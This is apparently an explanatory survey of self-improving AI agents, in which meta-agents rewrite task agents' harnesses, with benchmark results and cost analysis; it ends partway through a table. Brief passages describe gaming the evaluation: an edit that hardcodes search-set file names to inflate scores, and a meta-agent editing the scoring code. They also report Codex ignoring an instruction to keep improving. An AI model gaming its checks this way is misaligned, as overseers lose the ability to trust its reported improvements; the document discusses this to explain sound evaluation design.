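# Meta-Agents and Task Agents: Can an AI Agent Improve Itself in Its Own Domain?

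## The two roles and the claim that they need different capabilities

A self-improving AI agent is a program built on a language model that changes its own design to do better on later tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined machines designing more capable successors, and to EURISKO, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Some current systems retrain the model. Others rewrite only the instructions, tools and code around it, which is usually faster and easier to undo.

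When the model stays fixed, builders often use two agents, one that does the work and another that reads the results and rewrites the first. Some builders defend this division by arguing that doing a job well and getting better at it take different abilities. If they are right, an agent that excels in its own domain may still be a poor choice to improve itself there.

### Terms

An *agent* here is a program that calls a language model, usually with tools such as a command line, to carry out a task over several steps. Ren and colleagues write it as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's learned parameters and Σ is everything else. They call Σ the scaffold, but many recent papers call it the *harness*. It is everything around the model that can be edited without retraining, including prompts, tools, memory, skills (packaged instructions for a type of job) and control code. *HarnessCompass*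 (2026) sorts these parts into seven types. Tool implementations, sub-agent configurations and middleware (the code between the model and its tools) execute code and control interactions. The system prompt, tool descriptions, skills and memory guide the model's behavior.

The *task agent* does the work, and its score is the one that counts. The *meta-agent*, which papers also call an evolver, proposer or optimizer, edits a task agent. It relies mainly on the *trace*, the full record of a run: the task agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and any errors.

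*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) supplies a compact notation. Run a model M with a harness H in an environment E, and the result is a trace τ, which a scoring function J turns into a number y:

τ ~ Run(M, H, E),  y = J(τ)

The "~" means that τ is a random draw, because the same agent can handle the same task differently each time. *Task skill* is the average y that an agent in its current form gets in a domain. An editor's *improvement skill* is the rise in average y when it replaces H with H′. The editor may be a separate meta-agent or the task agent itself, so one agent can have both skills in different amounts.

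A *self-improvement loop* repeats four steps: run the agent, read the results, edit the agent, and keep or discard the edit. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, describe each round with three functions. P constructs a candidate version of the system, F gathers feedback on it, and R determines what the next round inherits. Some loops carry forward only the best version so far, while others store earlier versions in an *archive* and can branch from any of them. In both cases, a change must last to count as self-improvement. By the standard of *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, an agent that appends to a log under fixed rules has not revised its harness. *Test-time scaling* doesn't count either, because it spends more computation on each task, for example by making five attempts and submitting the best, without changing the agent's design.

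### One round of the loop

In an invented example, a company has a task agent that answers questions about its invoice workbooks. The agent starts with a short prompt and one tool, which runs Python code. The company has 100 past questions with known answers. It uses 50 of them, the *search set*, to guide edits to the agent, and the other 50, the *held-out set*, only to measure the result.

The task agent answers 31 of the 50 search questions correctly. The meta-agent can't tell from that score why the other 19 failed, so it reads their traces. Eight of the failed questions involved a date range and a workbook from the London office. The task agent had passed each date to a Python function that assumes American order, so 03/04/2026 was read as March 4 instead of April 3. The code ran without an error, and the task agent never looked further down the column, where an entry such as 17/04/2026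 would have ruled out the American order.

The meta-agent now adds a tool that scans a whole date column and works out which order fits every entry. It also adds a line to the prompt telling the task agent to call this tool before filtering by date. Then it runs the search set again. The task agent answers seven of the eight date questions correctly but fails one question it used to pass. The score rises from 31 to 37, so the loop keeps the edit. The held-out score also rises, from 30 to 34, so the repair carries over to questions that weren't used to find it.

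A worse edit could have raised the search score to the same 37. For example, the meta-agent might have added a line to the prompt naming the files in the search set that use British dates. The held-out score would then have stayed at 30.

### AutoAgent

Kevin Gu bluntly claimed that the two roles need different capabilities when he announced AutoAgent, an open-source library that runs a loop of this kind, in early April 2026 (reproduced in Xpod, 2026). The pattern came from autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent ran 700 experiments over two days to speed up the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, points out that Karpathy's agent was tuning a different and much smaller model, so the agent making the improvements was already separate from the model being improved.

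thirdlayer's *AutoAgent* applies the same cycle to a harness. According to its README, a person writes program.md, a text file with instructions for the meta-agent and a description of the kind of agent to build. The task agent's entire harness is in one file, agent.py. The meta-agent may change most of that file, but not the section that connects to the benchmark and records traces. Each benchmark task comes with tests that produce a score between 0 and 1, and the task agent runs inside a container, an isolated environment that protects the host machine. The meta-agent is whichever coding agent the user runs in the project folder. It edits agent.py, runs the tasks, reads the failure traces, and keeps the change if the total score rises. Otherwise, it reverts the change.

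According to Gu, the task agent started with only a command-line tool, the meta-agent used thousands of sandboxes in parallel, and the process ran for more than 24 hours. The meta-agent began testing small edits on individual tasks instead of the full suite. It also made the task agent check its own work, write unit tests and, in domains that needed them, use sub-agents. Gu adds that the task agent improved much more slowly when the meta-agent received only scores, without traces, but he gives no figure.

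He reported 96.5% on SpreadsheetBench and 55.1% on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and said both ranked first. Ma, Zhang and colleagues collected 912 questions from Excel forums for *SpreadsheetBench*, and the top score they list on the full set is 70.48%. Scores are much higher on a subset of 400 tasks that experts have reviewed, and Gu did not say which set he used. Around the middle of 2026 the top score on the subset's public leaderboard was 94.25%, according to GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*, so AutoAgent's figure was not listed there. Gu also did not say whether the task agent had one attempt at each task, which can change the score by several points. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) describes an agent that scored 91.25% on the subset in its best single run but solved 96.5% of the tasks at least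 once over seven runs.

Gu first called 55.1% on TerminalBench the top score for GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and later called it the highest on the leaderboard. The first, narrower claim is more reliable. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* ranks OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.5, first with 82.0%, and by October 2026 Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% on a revised version of the benchmark.

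Neither score shows whether splitting the roles helps, because Gu compared them with harnesses that people had built by hand, not with an agent that edited itself. His Xpod post has only this on self-editing: "splitting helps. we tried one agent improving itself. didn't work." He attributed the failure to a difference between being good at a domain and being good at improving in that domain, and said that the split lets each agent specialize. He published no data to support this. The post gives no model, benchmark, budget or score for the single-agent attempt, and thirdlayer's README doesn't compare the two setups either. Without those details, "didn't work" could mean that the agent broke its own code, that its edits ran but left the score flat, or that the score rose more slowly than with two agents.

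A difference in equipment could also explain Gu's result. AutoAgent's meta-agent is a finished coding agent, while its task agent starts with one tool. If Gu's single agent was that task agent, told to edit its own file, then he compared a well-equipped editor with a poorly equipped one, and the result had little to do with dividing the roles. Gu himself observed that a badly designed meta-agent produces poor task agents.

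### Reasons to expect two capabilities

The claim may still be right. In the invoice example, the task agent receives a question and a workbook and returns a number, while the meta-agent receives traces and a code file and returns an edited file. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build the same contrast into their system in *Hyperagents*. Their task agent starts from the task's inputs, while their meta-agent starts from the locations of the code and past evaluation results, and the number of rounds left. A meta-agent's edit also has to help on future questions without breaking answers that are already right, whereas a task agent's answer only has to be right for one question. Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish object-level skills, which act on the task, from meta-level skills, which act on the agent's own configuration.

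Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that gets better at writing poems does not necessarily get better at modifying its own code. It might improve its meter and imagery, which would not help it find the line in a control script that cuts off long drafts.

An edit is also harder to learn from than an answer. The effect of a new date tool appears only after a full rerun, and even then it may be hard to see. When Sigurðarson ran one unchanged spreadsheet agent five times over the same 100 tasks, 12 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. With that much variation, a single run isn't enough to distinguish a two-point improvement from luck. The meta-agent in *Hyperagents* may also propose edits that it expects to help many generations later, rather than immediately. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists causal evidence for why an edit helped as something future work still has to develop.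 A good editor therefore needs to judge which results to believe, as an experimenter does, while a task agent can do its own job well without that skill. EURISKO ran into this difficulty early. It could generate and modify its own rules, but Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on a human user who interpreted the outputs and pruned unproductive rules.

Other arguments concern what happens when one agent holds both roles in a single session. A language model works from a limited window of text, and an agent that has just spent 40 steps inside a workbook still has that material in its window when it starts redesigning itself. Whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. For example, an agent that wrongly reads 03/04 as a day in March will probably not notice the same mistake in a trace. *EvoAgent* (2026) cites Anthropic's experience with long software projects,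 in which a planner, a generator and a separate evaluator hand work to one another and start from fresh contexts. Anthropic reported that separating the agent that does the work from the agent that judges it was very effective. This is good evidence for separate sessions but weaker evidence for separate capabilities, because the same model might judge well with a clean context and a different instruction.

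The closest thing to direct evidence in Gu's announcement is a remark that Codex was a poor meta-agent, because it ignored the instruction never to stop improving and the task agents it produced gave up too early. Yet Codex ranks first on Codesota's list. High task skill with low improvement skill is what we would expect if the two roles need different capabilities. But Gu gave no figures and did not name the underlying model, and stopping early looks more like a habit that further training could change than an inability to diagnose failures.

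### The case for one underlying ability

The opposing view is that a strong general model has most of the capabilities both roles need. Improving an agent involves reading logs, guessing at the cause of an error and writing code to fix it. These are ordinary parts of programming, so the two roles need largely the same skills when the task is coding. Zhang and colleagues accept that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that rewrites its own code, can get better at modifying itself by getting better at its benchmark, because both are coding tasks. But they think the overlap is unlikely to hold outside coding.

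Spreadsheet work can also become coding. Sigurðarson notes that a language model given a spreadsheet problem will often use a Python library, which turns the task into a programming problem. AutoAgent's task agent almost had to start that way, because it began with only a command line. TerminalBench consists entirely of command-line work. The overlap should therefore be large on both of Gu's benchmarks, and a single agent should have had a fair chance on either. If he ran the single-agent attempt on one of them, its failure counts against the overlap argument, unless something other than a missing capability caused it. Without data, nobody can tell whether a missing capability was the cause.

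Training may also be closing whatever gap exists. Qizheng Zhang, a researcher, said in Heavybit's *Exploring Recursive Intelligence with Qizheng Zhang* that many labs have trained their models to improve a solution step by step, even when no harness tells them to try alternatives and compare the outputs. If so, a single model has at least part of both skills. Zhang had not worked on that kind of training, so this is an outsider's impression. Even if it is correct, a model that can improve an answer over several attempts may still be unable to redesign the agent that produces the answers.

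### Three questions that people run together

Debates about splitting the meta-agent from the task agent tend to mix up three questions: whether the two roles should be separate programs, whether they should use separate models, and whether they draw on separate capabilities. Answering one does little to answer the others.

Even if one ability drives both roles, there are good software-design reasons to put them in separate programs. A separate meta-agent has a fresh context and instructions written for one job. It can also revert an edit that breaks the task agent's file-writing tool, whereas an agent that breaks its own tool may have no way to repair it. Actual designs do not fit neatly into either self-editing agents or separate meta-agents. Zhou and colleagues classify systems by who forms the change: Self for the agent under improvement, Teacher for a separate updating role, and Joint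 for a combination. They classify the Darwin Gödel Machine as Joint because a diagnosis guides the coding agent's attempt to modify itself. A hyperagent, as Zhang and colleagues use the term, is one editable program that contains both a task agent and a meta-agent, so the roles remain distinct within a single program.

The meta-agent and the task agent can be separate programs and still call the same model. AutoAgent allows this, and Gu reported that a Claude meta-agent did better with a Claude task agent than with a GPT one. A builder can therefore consistently hold that the roles need separate programs but can share a model. Gu's explanation of why the single agent failed doesn't fit well with this. If the same weights serve well in both roles, then the model has both capabilities, and the split gives each role a different harness.

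Whether the capabilities are separate is an empirical question about how agents rank. Strong models will tend to beat weak ones at both jobs whether or not the capabilities are separate. The useful test is to hold the task agent, tasks and budget fixed, vary only the editor, and compare how the editors rank at improving the task agent with how they rank at doing the tasks themselves. If the rankings agree, the best task agent is also the best choice of meta-agent. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) partly addresses this by separating harness-updating, the ability to produce useful edits, from harness-benefit, the ability to gain from edits once they are made. Harness-benefit is not quite task skill, because an agent can already score well and still gain little from a better harness. Gu's single-agent attempt would need a different control, in which the same model, with the same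 tools and traces, edits its own file in one condition and a copy's file in the other.

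## A fixed meta-agent that rewrites a task agent

In AutoAgent and similar systems, only the task agent changes. The meta-agent keeps the same model, instructions and tools throughout. Since 2024, researchers have published results on such systems in far more detail than Gu gave.

### The loop, step by step

At the start of each round, the meta-agent reads the task agent's code, its scores on the search set and, in newer systems, its traces. It may also read earlier versions of the task agent. *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to agents that navigate and handle objects in simulated environments. Its meta-agent reads the traces of both rejected and accepted edits, so it has a record of what it has already tried.

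The meta-agent then writes an edit. Some systems let it change only the system prompt, while others let it rewrite the harness, the whole program around the model. Wider permission seems to help. In *EMHO*, a meta-agent that could edit only written skills raised search-set success by an average of 6.7 points in navigation and 10.5 in object handling. When it could edit the whole harness, the gains were 12.7 and 20.3 points. The model's weights, the tasks and the scoring code stay off limits. A meta-agent with access to the scoring code could raise the score without improving anything.

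A separate program runs the edited agent, called a candidate. It usually first tests the candidate on a few examples, which catches broken code in seconds, and then runs it on the full search set and saves the scores and traces.

*EMHO*, like AutoAgent, keeps a candidate only if it raises the search-set score. This is simple, but it discards an edit that lowers the score now and would have been a good basis for a later one. Systems with an archive store every working candidate and choose at the end. The loop then looks like this:

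```
store = empty
for each starting harness H:
    add H, its scores and its traces to store
repeat N times:
    candidates = meta_agent(store)      # read, diagnose, write code
    for each H in candidates:
        if H passes the quick test:
            run the task agent with H on the search set
            add H, its scores and its traces to store
best = harness in store with the highest search-set score
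run the task agent with best on the held-out set and report the score
```

The store also contains the starting harnesses, so the search can return one of them. *HERO* (2026) reruns one such system with GPT-5 as the meta-agent and keeps the initial harness when no candidate beats it.

### ADAS and its archive

Most early attempts to automate agent design tuned only the prompts. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, proposed that a meta-agent should write the whole agent in code. They argued that a general programming language can express any agent design and that language models already program well. They called the research area ADAS and their own algorithm Meta Agent Search.

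Their meta-agent is GPT-4, and the agents it writes run on GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model. A framework of fewer than 100 lines handles model calls and prompt formatting, so the meta-agent has to write only one Python function, which takes a question and returns an answer. The archive starts with hand-designed agents, including one that uses chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. In each round, the meta-agent reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes the code and reviews it twice for novelty and mistakes. If the code crashes, the meta-agent has up to five attempts to repair it. The new agent then enters the archive with its score, whether or not it beat the others.

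This rule lets a weak design become useful later. On ARC, a set of grid puzzles, the best agent used an elaborate process to criticize and refine its answers. That process combined ideas introduced in rounds 5, 11 and 12, which had not scored well initially.

Hu and colleagues ran the search for 30 rounds on each of four question sets and tested the resulting agents on held-out questions. In reading comprehension, the best discovered agent scored 79.4 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent. In multilingual grade-school math, it scored 53.4% against 39.0%. The gaps were much smaller in general knowledge (69.6% against 65.9%) and graduate-level science (34.6% against 31.6%), where the margins of error were about three points either way. In math, a search that began with an empty archive instead of the hand-designed agents did better,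 finding an agent that scored 67.5%, perhaps because it had no familiar patterns to copy.

These results show that a separate meta-agent can work, but not that the two roles need different capabilities. The stronger model designed agents for the weaker one, so its general strength could explain the gains. The meta-agent also used only code and scores. Hu and colleagues called this wasteful and listed reading run logs as future work.

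### Meta-Harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, March 2026) gives the meta-agent those logs. The meta-agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each harness it has tried has its own directory with the source code, scores and traces. *MoMHa* (2026) uses the same loop and stores a separate record for every model call.

One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens (word fragments) of this material, far more than a model can read at once. The meta-agent therefore looks things up as a programmer would, using one command to find lines containing a given phrase and another to print a file. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. About 41% were source code, 40% were traces, and only 6% were score summaries.

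The meta-agent decides for itself which earlier harness to build on and whether to fix one line or start over. Each harness is a single Python file, and a typical search tests about 60 of them in 20 rounds. When accuracy and cost both matter, the search returns a Pareto frontier, the set of harnesses that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

Lee and colleagues tried the system in three domains, with different models in the task agent:

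| Domain | Task agent's model | Tasks in the final test | Meta-Harness | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | GPT-OSS-120B | Held-out examples from three datasets | 48.6% | 40.9%, best hand-designed harness |
| Olympiad math | Average of five models | 200 new problems | 38.8% | 34.1% without retrieved examples |
| TerminalBench-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same 89 tasks as in the search | 76.4% | 74.7%, Terminus-KIRA |
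| TerminalBench-2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | The same 89 tasks as in the search | 37.6% | 35.5%, Goose |

In text classification, the task agent sees labeled examples one by one and then labels new ones. The winning harness lists every possible label, shows the most relevant past example of each, and sets similar examples with different labels side by side. Most of its advantage over ACE, the best hand-designed harness overall, came from one dataset, in which the agent predicts criminal charges from case descriptions. It scored 45% there to ACE's 29%, but scored two points less than ACE on a chemistry dataset. It added 11,400 tokens of context, compared with ACE's 50,800. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1% to ACE's 70.2%, so at least some of the improvement carried over.

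The math harness chooses solved problems from a collection of more than 500,000 and shows them to the model as examples. It sorts each new problem into one of four subject groups and searches differently for each group. It scored an average of 1.3 points higher than ordinary keyword search, which is a more informative comparison than its 4.7-point gain over using no examples. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness.

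On TerminalBench-2, the winning edit makes the harness run a command before the first model call that lists the machine's files, programming languages and package managers, and add the result to the prompt. The task agent then doesn't have to spend its first two to four turns finding this out. A hand-built harness, ForgeCode, still ranked higher with Opus 4.6, at 81.8%, although Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from its public code. Lee and colleagues searched for edits and tested them on the same 89 tasks, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, dispute how much of such gains is real.

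The TerminalBench-2 scores also bear on Gu's claim. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scores 58.0% when it does the benchmark's tasks itself. As the meta-agent, the same setup started from a harness that scores 74.7% and produced one that scores 76.4%. If that gain is real, an agent can improve another agent that is already much better at the task, and skill at a task is a poor guide to skill at improving agents. But 1.7 points is only about one and a half of the 89 tasks, too small a gain to settle the question.

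### Scores, summaries and full traces

Gu said that AutoAgent improved much more slowly without traces. Lee and colleagues measured the effect on text classification by varying what the meta-agent could read in addition to the source code and scores.

| Added to code and scores | Median candidate | Best candidate | Candidates better than a prompt with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
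| Summaries written by a language model | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

With full traces, even the median candidate beat the best candidate from either of the other searches. Summaries made almost no difference to the median. The gap is large, but these are search-set scores from a single domain, so its exact size may not hold elsewhere.

The likely reason is that a meta-agent has to find the step that went wrong before it can fix anything. Suppose a task agent takes 40 steps to total a column of invoices. At step 6, the harness cuts a long table to its first 100 rows to save space. At step 30, the agent adds up the rows it has, and at step 40 it submits a total that is too low. The meta-agent can't identify the cause from the score of 0. A summary might record only that the agent submitted the wrong total, and the meta-agent would then try to improve the arithmetic.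 The trace contains the shortened table, so the meta-agent can work out that the arithmetic was correct and the harness's row limit caused the failure. Whoever writes a summary has to decide which details matter before anyone has a theory of the failure, and could easily leave out the row limit.

Traces from several versions also help the meta-agent separate the effects of different edits. In the TerminalBench-2 search, the first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the task agent to clean up after itself. Scores fell by 5.6 and 6.7 points. In the third round the meta-agent noted that both candidates shared the new prompt and concluded that the task agent had been deleting things it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the fixes, and the loss shrank to 1.1 points. Three more edits to the control flow and prompt also failed. In round 7 the meta-agent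 left the existing code alone and added the list of installed software, and this version became the best candidate. Lee and colleagues picked this log as an illustration, so it is evidence of what the meta-agent can do but may not be typical.

Independent work on failure attribution, the problem of finding which step caused a failure, supports the same conclusion. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts labeled the component at fault and the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became unavoidable. A language-model agent then tried to identify both. It named the right step 17% of the time when it could read only what each component had produced, and 30% of the time when it could read the full trace, including what each component had received. The full trace also raised its accuracy on the component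 at fault from 54% to 66%. Letting it rerun the system from a suspect step raised step accuracy to only 33%.

Traces help a great deal, but the diagnosis is still wrong more than half the time. This is partly because the problem itself is hard, and even the experts' first labels for the decisive step agreed only moderately well. Later methods do better. In separate tests, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% step accuracy for a method that first filters out irrelevant parts of the trace. A meta-agent can work with lower accuracy because it sees many failures at once and can test a guess by running the edit.

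More traces are not always better, either. On GAIA2, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, *AutoSaddler* (2026) reached its best score after using 12 traces. It scored 10.5 points higher than Meta-Harness, which used 98 traces.

### How the meta-agent used its earlier designs

An archive should let later designs build on earlier ones. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested whether this happens in Meta Agent Search. Each search ran three times, with GPT-4o as the meta-agent, GPT-3.5 in the task agents, and the same four kinds of questions that Hu and colleagues used.

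The three versions differed only in which archived agents the meta-agent saw. In the cumulative version, the original design, it saw every earlier agent. In the parallel version, it saw only the seven initial hand-designed agents, so it could not learn from other rounds. In the evolutionary version, it saw the seven best agents so far.

The best hand-designed agent averaged 49.0 on held-out questions. The cumulative search raised this to 52.2, the evolutionary search to 55.2 and the parallel search to 55.9. The meta-agent did better when it ignored its earlier work than when it read all of it. The difference was greatest in math, where the cumulative search reached 41.2% and the parallel search 51.8%. El and colleagues favor the evolutionary search, which scored slightly higher than the parallel search on the search set, but with three runs each, the held-out results don't show which of the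 two is better.

This seems to conflict with Meta-Harness, whose meta-agent has access to everything it has tried. But Meta Agent Search puts the whole archive into the prompt, whereas the meta-agent in Meta-Harness chooses which files to open. Meta-Harness also has traces and a much stronger model, and Lee and colleagues think their workflow became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences, though Lee, Kim and colleagues find that past traces and the edit history each improve *EMHO*'s results.

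El and colleagues also measured how much the designs differed. If one agent solved the questions that another missed, a builder could deploy both and send each question to the better one. They recorded which questions each agent got right and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of records. For example, if two agents each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, their similarity is 1 when they solve the same 60 and 0.6 when only 36 of the questions they solve are the same.

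The agents tended to succeed on the same questions, particularly in the evolutionary search, where each new design descends from a few successful parents. Cosine similarity also rises when agents become more accurate, but a second measure without that bias gave similar results. The parallel search produced somewhat more variety than the evolutionary one. On average, 95.9% of the questions were solved by at least one of its 90 agents. This figure overstates the agents' combined ability, because two of the four question sets are multiple choice, and at least one of 90 agents will often pick the right option by chance.

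### When a search pays for itself

If the search for a new agent costs C₀ upfront and the agent then costs c per question, answering n questions costs C₀ + n·c. El and colleagues compared agents found by search with hand-designed agents on cost per correct answer. They treated the hand-designed agents as free to create, which leaves out the human labor that went into them.

Let a be the share of questions that the designed agent answers correctly, and let c′ and a′ be the cost and accuracy of the hand-designed agent. The two have the same cost per correct answer when

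(C₀ + n·c) / (n·a) = c′ / a′

which gives a break-even point of

n = C₀ / (a·c′/a′ − c)

In a hypothetical case, the search costs $300, about what Hu and colleagues paid for a run on one question set. The hand-designed agent costs 5 cents per question and is right half the time, so each correct answer costs 10 cents. The agent found by the search costs 6 cents per question and is right 80% of the time. After 5,000 questions, the total cost including the search is $600 for 4,000 correct answers, or 15 cents each. After 15,000 questions, it is $1,200 for 12,000 correct answers, or 10 cents each, and beyond that point the agent found by the search is cheaper per correct answer than the hand-designed one.

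The break-even point depends heavily on the designed agent's accuracy. At 62%, it would move to 150,000 questions. At 60%, the agent would never break even, because a 20% rise in accuracy would only cancel the 20% rise in running cost.

El and colleagues found that only the parallel search broke even, and only on two of their four datasets, reading comprehension and general knowledge, after about 15,000 questions. On math and science, no amount of use would have repaid the cost. Accuracy in math was about a third higher than the best hand-designed agent's, so the running cost must have been at least a third higher too. The agents designed by the meta-agent typically made more model calls per question, and those from the cumulative search cost the most to run.

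Cost per correct answer is a narrow test, though. In the invented case, suppose each extra correct answer saves the company $1 of staff time. For every 100 questions, the designed agent gives 30 more correct answers and costs $1 more to run, so the savings cover the $300 after about 1,030 questions.

The finding also comes from old models, and more recent systems can produce agents that are cheaper to run. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), harnesses from Meta-Harness cost an average of $0.351 per task, while hand-built ones cost between $0.398 and $0.561. *SkillMOO* (2026), which optimizes the written skills of software agents, spent between $1.76 and $13.73 on each of 12 tasks. Lower running costs alone recovered that spending after 5 to 682 uses, with a median of 45.

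The search is still expensive compared with a single test of the result. *MESH-Harness* (2026) puts the cost of Meta-Harness on four workloads at about $195, including $3.55 for the final tests. Most of the money goes to running candidates rather than the meta-agent. *AutoSaddler* reports that the meta-agent in Meta-Harness cost about $12.65 per edit on GAIA2, and that evaluating the edits cost considerably more. Testing each candidate on fewer, better-chosen tasks can reduce the cost. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) cut search costs on a version of TerminalBench by 67% to 80% this way, with similar final performance.

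### The meta-agent stays the same

A larger budget lets the meta-agent produce more candidates, but it doesn't make the meta-agent a better editor, because nothing in the loop scores or edits the meta-agent itself. By round 20 it has more experience only in the sense that it has more files to read. Its instructions, tools and method of diagnosis are the same as in round 1. If it tends to attribute failures to the prompt when the memory code causes them, it will do so in every round.

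People make those improvements instead. Claude Code in Meta-Harness follows a skill file that explains its role, the directory layout and what it must not change. Lee and colleagues found that revising this file affected search quality more than changing the number of rounds or candidates did. They recommend running several short trial searches to debug the file. The other source of improvement is a new model. Meta-Harness gets better when Anthropic releases a better coding agent, but redesigning 60 harnesses does not make it better. Hu and colleagues saw this limit in 2024 and noted that a meta-agent is itself an agent, so the same kind of search could improve it.

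*VERSE* (2026) gives an example of a fixed meta-agent that kept repeating a mistake. It adds a tool to Meta-Harness that lets the meta-agent test a draft edit before submitting it. The fixed meta-agent used the tool only on tasks that the current harness was failing, so its tests could show whether an edit fixed a failure but not whether it broke a task that already passed. The search ended with a lower score than Meta-Harness reached without the tool. When the meta-agent could revise its own procedure, it included passing tasks in the tests for 16 of 23 drafts.

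## Measuring improvement skill apart from task skill

A fixed meta-agent doesn't change during a search, so researchers can swap in another and see how the result changes. Most papers instead report a single end-to-end gain, the rise in a task agent's score after a meta-agent edits it. That gain depends on both agents, because the meta-agent has to write a helpful edit and the task agent has to use it. If the meta-agent adds a checklist to the prompt and the score stays flat, the checklist may be wrong, or the task agent may have skipped part of it.

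In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Minhua Lin and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as a meta-agent to edit several task agents for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real Python projects that an agent must fix by changing the code. A task agent running on the open model Qwen3-235B gained 17.3 points, while one running on Opus 4.6 gained 2.2. The meta-agent had the same instructions and budget both times, so a reader who saw only the gains could easily and wrongly credit the larger one to a better meta-agent. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who built the Evo-Bench benchmark for agents that improve their own harness, likewise object that existing evaluations don't separate improvements in the harness from the strength of the model inside it.

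### Holding the task agent fixed

The simplest control is to give several meta-agents the same task agent. In 2024, Brown, Labib and colleagues, in *Auto-Enhance*, took first steps toward a benchmark of this kind. A "top-level" agent tries to raise the scores of "reference agents" on tasks from existing benchmarks. The project's code repository, kept by Impact Academy, lists four tasks:

- make another agent more resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads
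- improve the harness of a machine-learning research agent
- pick the language model that works best in a given harness for fixing GitHub issues
- make a small model forget cybersecurity knowledge.

Brown and colleagues found that agents could harden other agents against prompt injection, repair nontrivial bugs in their harnesses and compare models within those harnesses, so agents could already do some of this work in 2024. But a total score over the four tasks wouldn't measure a single skill, because the tasks have little in common. Picking a model involves no edit to the harness, and unlearning, the remaining task, changes the model's weights.

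Later benchmarks are narrower. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents that edit another agent's prompts, tools and workflow over repeated cycles. *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents* (Siegel, 2026) covers 105 such runs and reports gains where success depended on tool use and workflow logic, but not where it depended on the underlying model's reasoning. A benchmark made up only of reasoning problems could therefore make every meta-agent look incompetent. *AIE-Bench* (2026) also gives the two roles to separate agents, but it includes self-improvement as well.

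A meta-agent tested with only one task agent may score well because its edits happen to suit that agent. Varying the agents in both roles independently addresses this problem.

### Seven meta-agents and six task agents

Lin and colleagues did this with seven models: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba. All seven served as meta-agents, and all but the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, also served as task agents. The study used three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (500 requests that each take three to six tool calls) and SkillsBench (86 tasks in 11 fields).

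The task agent works through a benchmark in batches. After each batch, the meta-agent receives the traces, outputs, scores and grader's feedback, and edits the harness for the next batch. Every pairing of meta-agent and task agent has the same starting harness, tasks, prompts and budget, so only the models differ.

Let f be the task agent's model, e the meta-agent, H₀ the starting harness and H_T the harness after the last edit. J(f, H) is the share of tasks that model f passes with harness H.

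Base(f) = J(f, H₀)

Δ(f, e) = J(f, H_T) − Base(f)

Update(e) = average of Δ(f, e) over a fixed set of task agents

Benefit(f) = largest Δ(f, e) over a fixed set of meta-agents

Base measures task skill, and Δ measures the end-to-end gain from one pairing. Update measures improvement skill by averaging over task agents, so the result doesn't depend on a single partner. Benefit measures how much a task agent can gain from another agent's edits. Improvement skill can also be measured by imp@k, which is the gain within k edits, or by the performance of an agent's descendants.

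The fixed set is the same for both averages and maxima: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. On SWE-bench Verified, these three task agents start at 74.2%, 73.2% and 20.7%. After edits by Opus 4.6, they reach 76.4%, 76.0% and 38.0%. The gains are 2.2, 2.8 and 17.3 points, so

Update(Opus 4.6) = (2.2 + 2.8 + 17.3) / 3 = 7.4

Qwen3-235B's benefit is the largest gain it gets as a task agent from any of the meta-agents. Its score rises by 17.3 points with edits from Opus 4.6, 17.1 with edits from Sonnet 4.6 and 19.3 with edits from another copy of Qwen3-235B, so its benefit is 19.3. A weakness of averaging gains across task agents is that one agent can dominate the result. More than three-quarters of Opus 4.6's updating score comes from Qwen3-235B, so on this benchmark the measure mostly reflects how much a meta-agent helps that task agent.

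### Weak models write edits as useful as strong models'

The table compares each model's own score on SWE-bench Verified with the updating gains, in points, that it achieved as a meta-agent.

| Meta-agent | Own score on SWE-bench Verified | Update, SWE-bench Verified | Update, MCP-Atlas | Update, SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
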